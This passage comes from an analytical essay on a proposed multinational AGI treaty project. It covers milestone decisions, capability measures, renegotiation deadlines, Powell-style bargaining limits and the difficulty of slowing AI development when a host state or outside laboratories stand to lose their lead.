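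Someone must also decide when the project has reached a milestone. Forethought would leave a dispute about AGI to an expert committee, which could run into the same trouble as the AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI. Many small steps would give members less reason to dispute each decision, because a member gains much less by disputing a milestone that moves one percentage point of ownership than one that moves 20.

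The choice of measure also matters. The coffee contracts removed the temptation to default because they followed the market price that created it, while Alcoa's index followed the wrong prices. A general score of AI ability could rise smoothly even if a model made a sudden advance in cryptography or weapons design. Separate tests of the abilities most useful in a conflict would track the temptation to default better, but those are the results governments most want to keep secret.

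### Setting dates for renegotiation

Forethought's treaty would be temporary. The members would have to agree on final terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. Intelsat also began with temporary terms, but its members expected the American lead to shrink before they renegotiated. Five years after AGI, a leading state might be stronger than ever. Its partners would know this from the start and have reason to press their demands or build alternatives while doing so could still make a difference.

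The members would be safer holding their most important negotiation before they expect anyone to have a decisive lead, and repeating it often. Frequent meetings help members correct mistakes and share news, but they do not remove the limit in Powell's argument, because they do not give the partner more to offer. At a discount factor of 0.9 a year, a member that could secure 0.5 will tolerate a fall as far as 0.444 within the year, whether its partner adjusts the payments once or every month.

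The members also need to decide what happens if they fail to agree. If the old terms continue, whoever benefits from them can keep them by refusing to negotiate. If the agreement ends, the member with the best outside option gains the most bargaining power. A neutral default, such as a pause in training until six founders agree on new terms, would put pressure on everyone, but only if the members could check that training had stopped.

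### Limiting the pace

Slower development addresses the problem most directly. In the example, no schedule of payments can keep the peace unless the fall from 0.5 to 0.3 takes at least a little over three years. Limiting the pace could split one dangerous jump into several smaller changes that the members could offset with payments.

A limit on computing power might not achieve this. Forethought considers a world in which algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. A training run at the limit of 10²⁷ operations would then match one that once needed 10³². The project could lower the limit, but only after its members noticed the change and agreed to act.

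Even one government may struggle to slow companies on its own territory. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked AI companies to pause work related to breaking encryption, partly because it feared China would steal it. He says it is unclear whether all of them did. He also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. Partners in a joint project would want some say in such reviews, because otherwise the host state could delay a model for its partners while its own agencies kept using it.

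Outsiders also make it harder for the project to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that other countries have laboratories too, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A project that slowed down alone would lose some of its lead. This could make a break between its members less likely, since each would gain less by seizing or leaving the project, but the host might refuse to slow down because it would lose that lead.
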